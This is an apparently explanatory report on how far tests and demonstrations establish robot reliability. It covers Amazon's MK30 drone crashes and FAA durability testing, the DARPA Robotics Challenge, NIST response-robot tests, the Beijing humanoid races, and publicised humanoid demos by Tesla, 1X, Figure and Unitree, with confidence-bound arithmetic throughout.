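The MK27 had extra protection against this kind of error. Two metal prongs under the drone, called squat switches, pushed in when it touched the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the software confirmed a landing only if at least two of the three sensors agreed, so a false lidar reading could not shut off the motors by itself. If each sensor wrongly indicated a landing once in 1,000 flights, independently of the others, at least two would be wrong on the same flight only about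 three times in a million. Real sensors can share a cause of failure, but rain that causes a false lidar reading is unlikely to push in a squat switch as well.

Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. One possible reason is that the MK27 was meant to be able to land in customers' backyards, whereas the MK30 drops its packages from the air. But the MK30 still has to land at its base. Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented the crashes. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that it now uses multiple sensor inputs so that a lidar error can't cause an accident. That may be true of the revised drone, but the two crashes within four minutes in December suggest that the safeguards remaining at the time were inadequate.

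Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025 and said the crashes were not the main reason. It had found that dust at its Arizona base could also interfere with the altitude readings. This is an example of distribution shift, because a drone can pass many tests in Oregon without being exposed to desert dust. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system on 12 March, and Amazon resumed deliveries in April.

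### A crane that was not there at the morning scan

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), both from NTSB Reports, describe the sequence of events. They are independent copies of the investigators' records.

| Time | Event |
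|---|---|
| 5:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a site about 1.25 miles from Amazon's base |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47 | The first drone leaves the base |
| 9:49 | It hits the crane |
| 9:56 | The second drone leaves |
| 9:58 | It hits the crane |

Amazon's planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the crane reached about 197 feet. The crew normally scanned from a rooftop in the morning and again around midday. The morning scan was probably accurate, but it was out of date about half an hour later. The crane then stood near the route for roughly two hours before the first collision.

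The operational design domain required a route clear of obstacles, and Amazon relied on people to check that it was clear. Checking more often would reduce the risk but not remove it, because even with hourly scans, a crane raised just after one could block the route undetected for nearly an hour. To avoid this, the drone would have to detect cranes itself, or Amazon would have to know about them before they went up.

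The second drone left more than seven minutes after the first one's flight data had stopped. The NTSB's records do not include Amazon's reason for launching it. A rule that grounded other drones as soon as one disappeared could have prevented the second collision, even if nobody yet knew about the crane.

Amazon said it was confident that there was no problem with the drones or their technology, according to Liberal.gr's *Επανεκκινούν οι παραδόσεις με drones της Amazon στην Αριζόνα*, which relays TechCrunch. The company still introduced closer visual inspections for moving obstacles such as cranes. Only months earlier, it had used construction cranes to test the drone's obstacle avoidance, as FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reported. Even if no part malfunctioned, those tests evidently did not establish that the drone would avoid a crane on a real delivery route.

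### Wires and buildings near the customer

Most of the later accidents reported in the news happened close to homes. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's backyard in Waco, Texas, then made an emergency landing. In February 2026, another hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, where Amazon had started deliveries the previous December, according to FOX Business' *Amazon Prime Air drone crashes into Texas apartment building*. Amazon said the drone was in vertical flight at the time.

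A year after the Waco accident, an Amazon drone in Huntington Woods, Michigan, rose into a fibre-optic cable after delivering shampoo. It lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* quotes the customer, who saw that the drone was under a wire and about to climb into it. The FAA is still investigating the cause, but the resemblance to Waco suggests that Amazon had not solved the problem of thin cables above a delivery point.

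Amazon says such incidents are extremely rare. Its drones have delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 and now make nearly 6,000 deliveries a day. At one accident per 100,000 deliveries, Amazon would have an accident about every 17 days. If it reached its goal of 500 million deliveries a year, the same rate would mean about 14 a day.

### How the FAA tests durability and reliability

For small, low-risk drones, the FAA can judge a design by requiring the manufacturer to fly the complete aircraft for many hours without a serious failure, which it calls durability and reliability testing. Makers of conventional aircraft have to analyse how their systems could fail, but the FAA considered that unnecessary for a small, relatively simple drone. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) sets out the rules for the MK27-2, a version of the MK30's predecessor.

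The manufacturer first submits a concept of operations, which describes where, how and in what weather it wants to fly, and this determines the test conditions. A company could make the test easier by proposing only calm, dry weather, but the FAA would then restrict the drone to those conditions in service. People making a demonstration video can choose easy conditions without accepting any such restriction.

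The tests have to cover the full range of speeds, loads, temperatures and winds, including the worst combinations, on routes that represent the intended work. They must also use the highest planned number of drones per pilot, which was 20 for the MK27-2. The manufacturer can't rely on exceptionally skilled pilots or do extra maintenance. Once a drone has started the tests, the manufacturer must report every flight it makes, including the bad ones.

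The number of test hours depends on the risk to people below. The FAA first proposed to base it on population density, but decided that this could be misleading. A drone might cross a crowded city above an empty greenway, or fly over an industrial area where few people live but many work. The agency therefore considers the actual operating environment. A drone that sprays crops in the countryside needs fewer test hours than the same drone delivering packages in a city. The criteria include no figures, so the FAA and the manufacturer settle the details for each project.

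A drone fails if it loses control, leaves its permitted area, makes an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area or suffers a "loss of flight". Loss of flight means the drone can't complete the flight as planned, and includes any collision. By that definition, the crane collisions would count as failures even if every part worked as designed. The Waco flight would count too, although Amazon called its ending a "safe contingent landing".

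One commenter asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, and the FAA replied that none would. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked that a single failure not automatically restart the count if the manufacturer found the cause and proved it had fixed it. The FAA did not add such a rule. The coalition had a reasonable point about cost, but flights before a repair are weak evidence about the repaired drone.

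The same reasoning makes it harder to change a design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency pointed out that requiring many hours of testing discourages manufacturers from changing the aircraft. The FAA replied that its ordinary rules for changing an approved design also apply to drones, and that it was still developing procedures for drones approved through such testing. Amazon would need to apply again for a different model. It had applied for the MK27 in October 2017, and the final criteria took effect only in February 2022. Amazon was flying the MK30 under an FAA exemption when the drones hit the crane.

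### What 1,070 flight hours can establish

Amazon reports that the MK30 flew 1,070 hours over more than 6,300 flights before it met the company's standards. The average flight lasted about ten minutes. Testing began with tethered flights, continued in a caged area and ended with free flights outdoors, which the FAA monitored.

Even if all of these flights had used the final design in realistic conditions and none had failed, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about one per 360 hours, or one per 2,100 flights. At 6,000 flights a day, that rate would allow nearly three failures daily. The programme's actual evidence was weaker because it included tethered and caged flights. Two drones also collided at Pendleton in September 2024 during tests of flight with a failed motor.

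Customer flights now provide much more evidence. If Amazon made 200,000 deliveries in 2026 and the accidents in Richardson and Huntington Woods were its only failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one per 32,000 deliveries, roughly 15 times lower than the test programme could show. But 200,000 is a cautious reading of "hundreds of thousands", and other failures may not have been reported. Nobody outside Amazon can calculate the rate properly without a full count of flights and failures from the company.

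Before resuming service in 2025, Amazon flew another 908 hours to test its software upgrade, about 85% as many as in the original programme. If those flights had no failures, they would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 300 hours. The test was substantial by the standards of robotics, but too short to reveal most faults that appear once in 10,000 hours.

Engineers can learn how a drone copes with some rare failures sooner by causing them deliberately than by waiting for them to happen in ordinary flights. Amazon describes tests in which software stops one of the MK30's motors or disables its main flight computer, to check that the drone can recover. The FAA's criteria for the MK27-2 also require tests of probable failures, including the loss of a motor, the satellite signal or the radio link.

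### What the method leaves uncovered

The FAA's criteria do not require the MK27-2 to detect and avoid obstacles by itself. The pilot must be able to redirect it around a moving hazard, and Amazon has to test automatic avoidance only if it seeks approval for that feature. The FAA reasoned that there are several ways to reduce collision risk. However, a pilot can redirect the drone around an obstacle such as a crane only if someone has noticed it.

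The criteria also don't require bird-strike tests. The FAA considered such strikes unlikely, and less serious for a small drone with nobody on board. If a drone carries an emergency parachute, the manufacturer has to show that the parachute doesn't interfere with normal flight, but not that it works. For rain, snow and ice, the manufacturer can either design the drone to fly safely in them or accept a ban on doing so. A manufacturer that accepts the ban also needs either operating limits that prevent the drone from entering such weather accidentally or a way for it to detect the weather and escape.

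Hazards that engineers test separately can cause trouble together. In February 2025, Amazon placed a cart in a delivery area at Pendleton and flew another drone above a hovering MK30. The MK30 descended to avoid the other drone and hit the cart, according to NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025). After coming to rest, the MK30 took off again without a command, began to swing and crashed. The FAA's rule about the worst combinations of conditions covers factors such as wind and weight, but it can't list every pair of obstacles a drone might meet in a backyard.

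The method also applies only to fairly small aircraft. ASTM, a standards organisation, limits its version to electric drones with no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, flying no higher than 400 feet and never over open-air gatherings. An 89-pound MK27-2 at its maximum cruising speed of 60 knots has about 14,000 foot-pounds, well within the energy limit.

The FAA reviews a drone's design separately from how a company runs its service. It considers matters such as staff procedures when it decides whether to allow the operation. Amazon's schedule of two rooftop scans a day therefore falls largely outside durability and reliability testing, although the schedule was central to the crane accident.

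The FAA has also proposed general rules, called Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight. In its response, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association cited the crane collisions and argued that two crashes into the same obstacle pointed to a systemic problem. Part 108 was still a proposal when FLYING reported this in November 2025, so it had not replaced durability and reliability testing.

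## Robot competitions and standard tests for rescue robots

Competitions are more informative than company videos because outsiders set the tasks and spectators see the failures. But most give each robot too few attempts to measure its reliability. The best-documented competition is the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots run by the US military's research agency. Its finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015.

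### The DARPA finals of 2015

Each robot had one hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut with a power tool, cross rough ground or debris, climb stairs and do a surprise task. Each task was worth one point. Every team had two runs, on successive days, and was ranked by the better one.

Two dozen robots competed in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, according to *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* (Knight, 2015). Three teams scored all eight points in one of their runs, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015). The South Korean team KAIST won because it finished fastest, in 44 minutes. The other two teams with full scores were IHMC, from Florida, and Carnegie Mellon University, with its robot CHIMP.

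Completing the course once in two attempts gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 2.5% on the success rate. Completing it both times would have raised the bound to 22%. Counting only the better run also favours erratic robots. A robot with an independent 90% chance of completing each of the eight tasks will complete all eight in 43% of runs, but has a 68% chance of doing so at least once in two runs.

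WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, completed seven of the eight tasks on both days. According to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, it was the only team that attempted every task without a fall or physical help from people. Under DARPA's scoring, a team that scored eight points one day and none the next would have ranked above WPI-CMU.

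The scores also depended on human operators, who worked out of sight of the course over a data link that DARPA restricted in places. Typically an operator marked an object such as a valve in the camera image, and the robot then planned its steps and kept its balance. No robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, according to Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*

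### Why the robots fell

Atkeson and his co-authors, members of WPI-CMU, asked the other teams what had gone wrong. The top six teams all reported major operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. Time pressure seems to have affected the people more than the robots, since Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast.

*NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a typical bad run by the German team NimbRo. An operator triggered the wrong motion, and the robot also got caught on a piece of debris. The crew had never practised freeing it, and the motors overheated while they tried, which made the task even harder.

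Other failures came from small differences between practice and the finals. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The robot from the Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell. WPI-CMU had to change settings that had been stable on its replica of the course, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. In an earlier DARPA project on walking robots, behaviours that had worked perfectly in the teams' laboratories became erratic on an "identical" setup at DARPA's site.

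IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all tested extensively in simulation and on replica courses, yet each had an undetected programming error that caused a fall or poor performance. IHMC's error contributed to a fall on the stairs on the first day. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* reported that IHMC's robot finished the second day's run with a damaged hip.

Fear of such damage had also limited rehearsals. At the 2013 trials, tethers caught robots that fell, according to Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge*. When DARPA held a rehearsal for the finals without tethers, IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most of the tasks. WPI-CMU thought a fall could wreck its robot, a Boston Dynamics Atlas. Even without falls, its Atlas went only hours, or at most days, between hardware failures. If it failed once every five hours on average, about 18% of one-hour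 runs would include a failure.

WPI-CMU avoided falls partly by going slowly, and finished its first run about 30 seconds before the time limit. Its software also estimated the forces on the robot and froze it when it was about to lose its balance, which gave the operator time to step in. This saved the robot from several falls in practice and at the finals. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes this approach as a deliberate strategy for avoiding failures that would require people to go onto the course.

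People can't walk into a radioactive building to pick up a fallen robot. Atkeson and colleagues judge that, among the teams that attempted every task, only CHIMP and their own robot might have survived both days if these had been real missions. They have an obvious interest in that judgment, but falls and rescues in front of a crowd are hard to misreport. They also write that robotics researchers had produced many convincing videos, but that most robots performed poorly once somebody else controlled the test.

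The public mostly saw the robots fall. IEEE Spectrum's compilation of the falls drew 1.4 million views in its first month, but it was as selective as a promotional video because it showed only failures.

More runs would have helped to explain the failures as well as count them. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports 33 timed runs by a humanoid on simulated bomb-disposal tasks. The robot succeeded in 19 runs, fell in ten, and in four got into a walking position from which it couldn't recover. Its success rate was 58%, with a lower bound of about 42%. However, the team used the runs to guide further development, so the system may have changed between runs. Incorrect force readings accounted for six failures. A fault that occurs at that rate has about a 67% chance of not appearing in a two-run contest.

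### How NIST tests a response robot

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has developed tests for robots that emergency services and bomb squads might buy. Each test measures a single ability, such as climbing stairs or turning a handle, on an apparatus with fixed dimensions. NIST says this lets laboratories compare results from different places and years. The standards body ASTM publishes the test methods after users, developers and test administrators agree on them.

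NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* tells testers to keep the robot in the same configuration for the whole set of tests. Otherwise a team could fit a heavy arm for the lifting test and remove it for the speed test, and a buyer would be comparing scores from two different configurations. The operator has to work out of sight and sound of the robot. NIST recommends 10 to 30 repetitions. It also recommends an expert operator, so that the result reflects the best the robot can do.

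In ASTM E2829, a standard test of sustained speed, a robot drives along a 24-metre line, steers round an obstacle near the end and returns to the line. The tester marks each lap as a success or a fault on a printed form. According to NIST, the robot demonstrates 80% reliability with 80% confidence if it completes 10 laps with no faults, 20 with one or 30 with three.

These thresholds follow from the binomial distribution. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance of ten clean laps is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The chance of at most one fault in 20 laps is 0.8^20 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8^19, or about 7%. The last column of the table gives the bound at the stricter 95% level.

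| Laps | Most faults permitted | Chance that a robot with an 80% success rate passes | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11% | 74% |
| 20 | 1 | 7% | 78% |
| 30 | 3 | 12% | 76% |

At 80% confidence, a robot that just misses the standard may pass up to 20% of the time. The thresholds look stricter than this requires, but the margin is useful if a tester responds to a fault by continuing to 20 laps and then to 30. A robot with an 80% success rate then has three chances to pass and does so about 19.5% of the time, just within the limit.

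An 80% success rate is modest for a robot that might be carrying a bomb. If a mission had five steps and the robot completed each one 80% of the time, it would finish only about a third of its missions. A robot can also pass two tests separately but fail when it has to do both at once, so NIST then combines tests, for example by having the robot handle objects while standing on ramps.

Testing the whole DARPA course this way could take ten hours per robot for ten clean runs, or 240 hours for two dozen robots, assuming none broke. NIST's tests are practical to repeat because they are short and narrow.

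Competitions and standard tests can support each other. NIST uses competitions to refine its test apparatus before emergency responders try it. In RoboCupRescue, a contest built around the standard tests, robots have also searched a 400-square-metre maze for simulated victims, according to RoboCup (2021). The repeated tests measure how reliable each of a robot's skills is, and the maze shows whether the robot can combine them.

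### The Beijing half-marathons

Humanoid races have brought back the DARPA format with far more entrants and a simpler task. In April 2025, 20 teams entered a half-marathon in Beijing's E-Town district and six finished, according to ECNS's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reported that operators had to guide most of the robots throughout. Each team ran the race once, so the 30% completion rate applies to the field as a whole and not to any one robot.

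A year later more than 100 teams took part, and about 40% of them used autonomous navigation. To encourage autonomy, the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that a remote-controlled robot from the phone maker Honor finished in 48:19, which the adjustment raised to 57:59. Honor's autonomous robot Lightning won in 50:26, well under the human record of 57:20.

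Autonomous robots could still get help from people. The robot Lightning hit a barricade and fell during the final sprint, and staff adjusted it before it finished (ECNS, *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon*, 2026). The rules permitted human intervention for autonomous robots in only four situations (李, *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号*, 2026). The Beijing Municipal Government (2025) had also announced that each team would get an assistant who could help map the course, much as Tesla's staff prepared its demonstration routes.

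Tiangong Ultra returned and finished in 1 hour and 15 minutes with no human intervention, according to *影／北京觀眾驚呼「今年機器人跑真快！」 去年冠軍進化神速* (任, 2026). If so, its run is better evidence than Lightning's that a humanoid can cover the distance alone, although it was 25 minutes slower. By the rule of three, 21.1 kilometres without a failure is compatible with a failure rate as high as one every 7 kilometres. With one failure, as in Lightning's case, the upper bound is one every 4.4 kilometres.

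Even those bounds are too favorable to a robot that people notice only because it did well, since picking the best robot from a large field is like picking the best of many takes. If each of 100 robots had a 5% chance of a clean run, the chance of at least one clean run would be 99%.

China Services Info's *Robots outrun humans at marathon* (2026) reported a record completion rate for the 2026 race, but there had been only one earlier race, so any rate above 30% would be a record. The organisers should have much better data, because a judge in a golf cart followed each robot and logged rule violations, battery swaps and penalty times, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). That report gives the winner's time but doesn't count swaps or falls. With the full logs, buyers could see which robots needed a new battery or a person to pick them up.

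Du Xiaodi, an engineer on the race's winning team, said that running faster may not seem meaningful but helps to develop sturdier structures and better cooling, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). Overheating had stopped robots at the DARPA finals, so nearly an hour of fast running is progress. But conditions on a city road change with the weather and the route, and BGR describes the 2026 course as harder than the previous one. ASTM International's *ASTM E3380/E3380M-23* (2023) specifies an endurance test on terrain that any laboratory can rebuild, which allows comparisons between robots or years.

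### The 100 metres in 8.86 seconds

In August 2026, 666 teams brought 2,056 robots to the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). On 25 August, one of the robots ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds. ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026) reported that the robot then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell, with sparks flying from its waist.

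The speed was not a fluke, since a robot had run 9.39 seconds three days earlier and Tiangong Ultra won the final the next day in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026) reported that the best time at the 2025 Games was 21.50 seconds. This is a remarkable improvement in one year, and a single properly timed run is enough to show that a humanoid can go that fast.

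A record is the best of many attempts, and it doesn't show how many other attempts ended in a fall or whether engineers replaced parts between rounds. The clock also stops at the finish line, so the crash into the barrier didn't affect the robot's time. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the run a significant milestone, but said the fall raised harder questions about whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

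A sprint, like a backflip, is weak evidence that a robot can handle objects. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". The same is largely true of a running track, but a bag of crisps changes shape when a robot picks it up.

The organisers could test part of what Hong asks about with very little extra time. One robot would sprint ten times without repairs, coming to a controlled stop after each run with no barrier to catch it. Ten successes would meet NIST's threshold for 80% reliability at 80% confidence, but only for that track.

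## Humanoid robots shown to the public

Outside races and games, most people see humanoid robots in company videos or at launch events, where the maker chooses the task and decides how much to say about human help. Tesla, 1X, Figure and Unitree all gave widely watched demonstrations between October 2024 and October 2026, and they differed widely in how much they disclosed.

### Tesla's Optimus serves drinks

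At the Cybercab unveiling in October 2024, several of Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks. "Optimus is not a canned video. It's not walled off," Musk said. According to Understanding AI, it is pretty clear that people were steering the robots remotely, because the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software was not. This is an inference, and Understanding AI does not cite an admission by Tesla.

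A live event rules out some of the tricks used in promotional videos, such as cutting out a dropped glass or speeding up the footage, but the audience still can't see whether a person is controlling the robot. A sceptical guest might have asked for a different drink to check that the robot was not following a script. A robot with a human operator would easily pass that test, and the guest would mistakenly gain confidence in its software.

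If operators were in control, the event was evidence only about the hardware, as was the video of Stanford's teleoperated PR1. Epoch AI looked for autonomous robots that could take out the rubbish and found a much more modest Optimus demonstration. In a training warehouse, the robot picked up a bag, opened the lid of an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in. It did not take the bag out of an indoor bin, close it or find its way outside.

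### 1X launches NEO

The robotics company 1X launched NEO, a humanoid for the home, in October 2025 and called it "consumer-ready". A person off to the side was steering it, according to an AFP report in The Standard. 1X's own account is more complicated. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), an article and film from the small website Token Runner, collects the relevant statements.

When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO, a voice said, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." Marques Brownlee, a technology reviewer who had not tested the robot, said everything in the Journal's video was teleoperated. He added that 1X had labelled the two scenes in its own video that weren't teleoperated, which show NEO getting the door and putting away dishes. 1X's Bernt Børnich replied that every action the company's video presented as AI, with on-screen text, was fully autonomous.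 He also said 1X had chosen not to promise anything that didn't already work.

If Børnich is right, 1X was more open than most of its competitors. But it labelled only the autonomous scenes, so viewers had to infer that a person might be controlling NEO in the others. Someone who missed the labels or saw only a short clip could easily assume that NEO did everything by itself. 1X's post of the launch video on X had about 69 million impressions by late October 2026, and the text of the post doesn't mention autonomy.

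1X now says that NEO works autonomously by default and that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely through any chore it can't do on its own. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, and 1X plans to begin American deliveries in 2026. A buyer can't tell from "by default" what share of ordinary chores NEO can finish without an Expert, and would also want to know when an operator can see into the house and what the robot records.

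### Figure claims full autonomy

Figure, a Californian company, makes much stronger claims. On 13 May 2026 it livestreamed its humanoids sorting parcels for eight hours. Each robot had to find a parcel's barcode and put the parcel on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, wrote that the robots were "fully autonomous running Helix-02", the company's control software (Tech Times, *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts*, 2026). Figure then decided to keep going until something failed. After 64 hours the robots had sorted more than 80,000 parcels, according to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*.

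Some viewers thought the robots' hand gestures showed that a human was operating them. In Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), Adcock denied any teleoperation and said that a robot lifts its left hand out of the way every time it turns left for a parcel, which anyone could check against the footage. The gesture was weak evidence of an operator in any case, because Figure trained the original Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperated examples, and a policy can copy the habits of the people it learns from. But viewers can't rule out from the footage that someone occasionally took over, so his denial rests on his word.

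The livestream is much better evidence than a short clip because it included mistakes, such as misjudged grips and dropped bags. It also showed that the hardware could work for days, with robots taking turns to recharge. But the conveyor looped back to the start, so the robots handled the same parcels repeatedly. The total of eighty thousand is therefore weaker evidence of how well they would handle unfamiliar parcels than it appears.

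The success rate is also unclear. Adcock told Bloomberg that the robots took about three seconds per parcel and that Figure's goal was a 90% success rate in turning parcels over for scanning. At that speed, a robot that met the goal would leave a parcel the wrong way up about every 30 seconds. Figure had claimed 95% accuracy for an earlier one-hour video of a similar task. The company may have measured different things, but without knowing how it defined success in each case, nobody can tell whether the robots had improved.

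Adcock's descriptions are worth checking against other people's. In February 2025 he wrote that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for the carmaker BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one Figure robot was working in the plant at any time, practising with parts outside production hours. The robot began working during live production the following month. The partnership was real, but Adcock had described roughly what he hoped it would become.

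In September 2026 Figure published something closer to a test. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had a humanoid running its new software, Helix 2.5, tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules, which Figure fixed beforehand:

- The robot had never encountered the homes or the toys, towels and bedding, and Figure used one fixed version of the software for each task.
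- The robot had to finish the whole task, with no credit for part of it. In the living room, that meant putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket, at no more than a minute per toy.
- A folded towel's four corners had to be within about an inch of each other, and each towel could take at most three minutes.
- If a person had to intervene for safety, the attempt counted as a failure.

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure also tested a policy that had the same task training but had not first learned from the company's large collection of videos of people. That policy succeeded only 9% of the time in blind evaluations. The gap is strong evidence that the videos helped, which was the main point of the experiment.

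If the attempts were independent, the 95% lower bound on the success rate would be about 52%. But there were about 14 attempts per home, and attempts in the same room probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger. The results also come from Figure alone, and nobody had independently peer-reviewed them when Gulf News covered them in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

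Adcock (2026) posted four hours of footage from the homes. That is only about 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, so the footage probably shows only some of them. In one clip, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the robot fails to grasp the last object, tries again from another angle and succeeds. In another, it takes more than five minutes to fold four towels. A viewer who saw only such clips would probably guess a success rate well above 56%. Figure deserves credit for publishing the 56% rate and for saying that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

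### Unitree's H2-X loses a leg

The Chinese company Unitree unveiled its H2-X humanoid on 21 October 2026 with a video of it kicking in a car door, lifting the front of a vehicle and flipping off a platform about four metres high. Unitree said the robot was for security work and emergency rescue. The next day, at a conference in Hangzhou, an H2-X attempted a side flip during a kung fu routine, fell and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Its shares rose 20% the day after the fall.

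The fall does not prove that the video was misleading, although many people online took it as proof. A single failed attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate up to 95%, and the robot was attempting a different flip from the one in the video. The damage is more informative than the missed landing. Unitree promotes the H2-X as resistant to impacts, but World Journal reported that its leg came off when it fell onto a cushioned mat. The cause is still unknown.

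The video omitted the number of takes, as such videos usually do, and Token Runner found no statement about whether the robot was autonomous. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reported that the video included a small-print warning to stay at least two or three metres away. The warning is sensible because the robot can dent a car door, but a rescue robot has to get closer than that to the person it is rescuing. In March, a Unitree robot performing in Shaanxi approached the audience with its arms swinging and hit a young boy in the face, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026).

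### Why a kung fu routine says little about housework

A kung fu routine, like a sprint, takes place on a floor that hardly changes, and the routine's designers know every movement in advance. Engineers can therefore rehearse it many times in simulation before the robot performs it.

Handling objects is different because the robot has to deal with things its designers have not measured. Karol Hausman gives the example of picking up a Coke can, which might be full or empty, wet or dry, upright or on its side. The robot has to find the can with its cameras and close its fingers in the right place, firmly enough to hold it without crushing it. Epoch AI points out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off without trouble when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

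A reporter for Understanding AI saw a robot from the Chinese company Galbot taking boxes off shelves in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It needed about 40 seconds per item, though Galbot said newer versions were twice as fast. The company had to train the robot on every new product the warehouse stocked.

People still tend to credit a dancing humanoid with other human abilities. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics told Ars Technica that a robot arm doing a dance move may simply seem "cool", but viewers assume much more when a humanoid does the same move. The assumption works well for people because they learn everyday skills long before acrobatic ones. An adult who can do a backflip can almost certainly also pour a drink and answer a question about it, but a robot may have learned only the backflip.

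Makers sometimes encourage this impression. During Figure's livestream, staff responded to viewers' comments by putting name tags on the robots, naming them Frank, Rose, Jim and Bob. Hurst said many startups "kind of prey on" viewers' assumptions to raise money, though his own company competes with them for investors. Hausman told Understanding AI that people, including him, are not very good at judging what is impressive in robotics. If an expert finds this hard, ordinary viewers can't be expected to do it from a video alone.

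### How many videos state who is in control

On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six humanoid makers to see whether each video or the maker's page stated the robot was acting by itself.

| Maker | Videos | Statement about autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 3 | Autonomous |
| AGIBOT | 1 | Partly labelled |
| Boston Dynamics | 3 | None |
| Unitree | 1 | None |
| UBTECH | 1 | None |
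| 1X | 1 | Not checked, because there were no captions to read |

Half the videos had no statement, and Figure made all three that claimed full autonomy. Ten videos are too few to estimate how common such labels are, especially as six come from two companies. Unitree had labelled another post "Fully Autonomous" the month before, so choosing a different video could have put Unitree in a different row. Token Runner recorded only what the makers stated, without verifying it.

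A missing label doesn't mean a person was steering the robot. But Dipam Patel, the Purdue researcher, advised Ars Technica's readers to be very sceptical of a robot's autonomy unless its makers explicitly claim it. On his advice, viewers should doubt at least half of these videos, including some that may show fully autonomous robots. Makers whose robots are autonomous therefore have a good reason to say so.

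### What robots do reliably

In its 2026 review, Epoch AI judged only one of the 11 object-handling tasks, warehouse picking, to be in regular commercial use. It considered parcel sorting, laundry folding and bedroom tidying validated in the laboratory. The figures below are Epoch AI's, except the speed for Benjie Holson's household challenges, which comes from Understanding AI.

| Task | Robot | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
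|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking and unloading | Amazon's Vulcan, Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Over 99%, based on interviews with roboticists | Similar or faster |
| Inserting connectors into battery packs | Humanoids at the battery maker CATL | 99%, claimed | Similar, claimed |
| Folding towels for businesses | DYNA Robotics | 99% passed quality checks | About 60%, for napkins |
| Sorting parcels | Figure's earlier humanoid | 95%, claimed | About a quarter |
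| Threading shoelaces | ByteDance's GR-RL | 83% | About a fifth |
| Holson's household challenges | Physical Intelligence | 52% | Mostly a quarter to a tenth |

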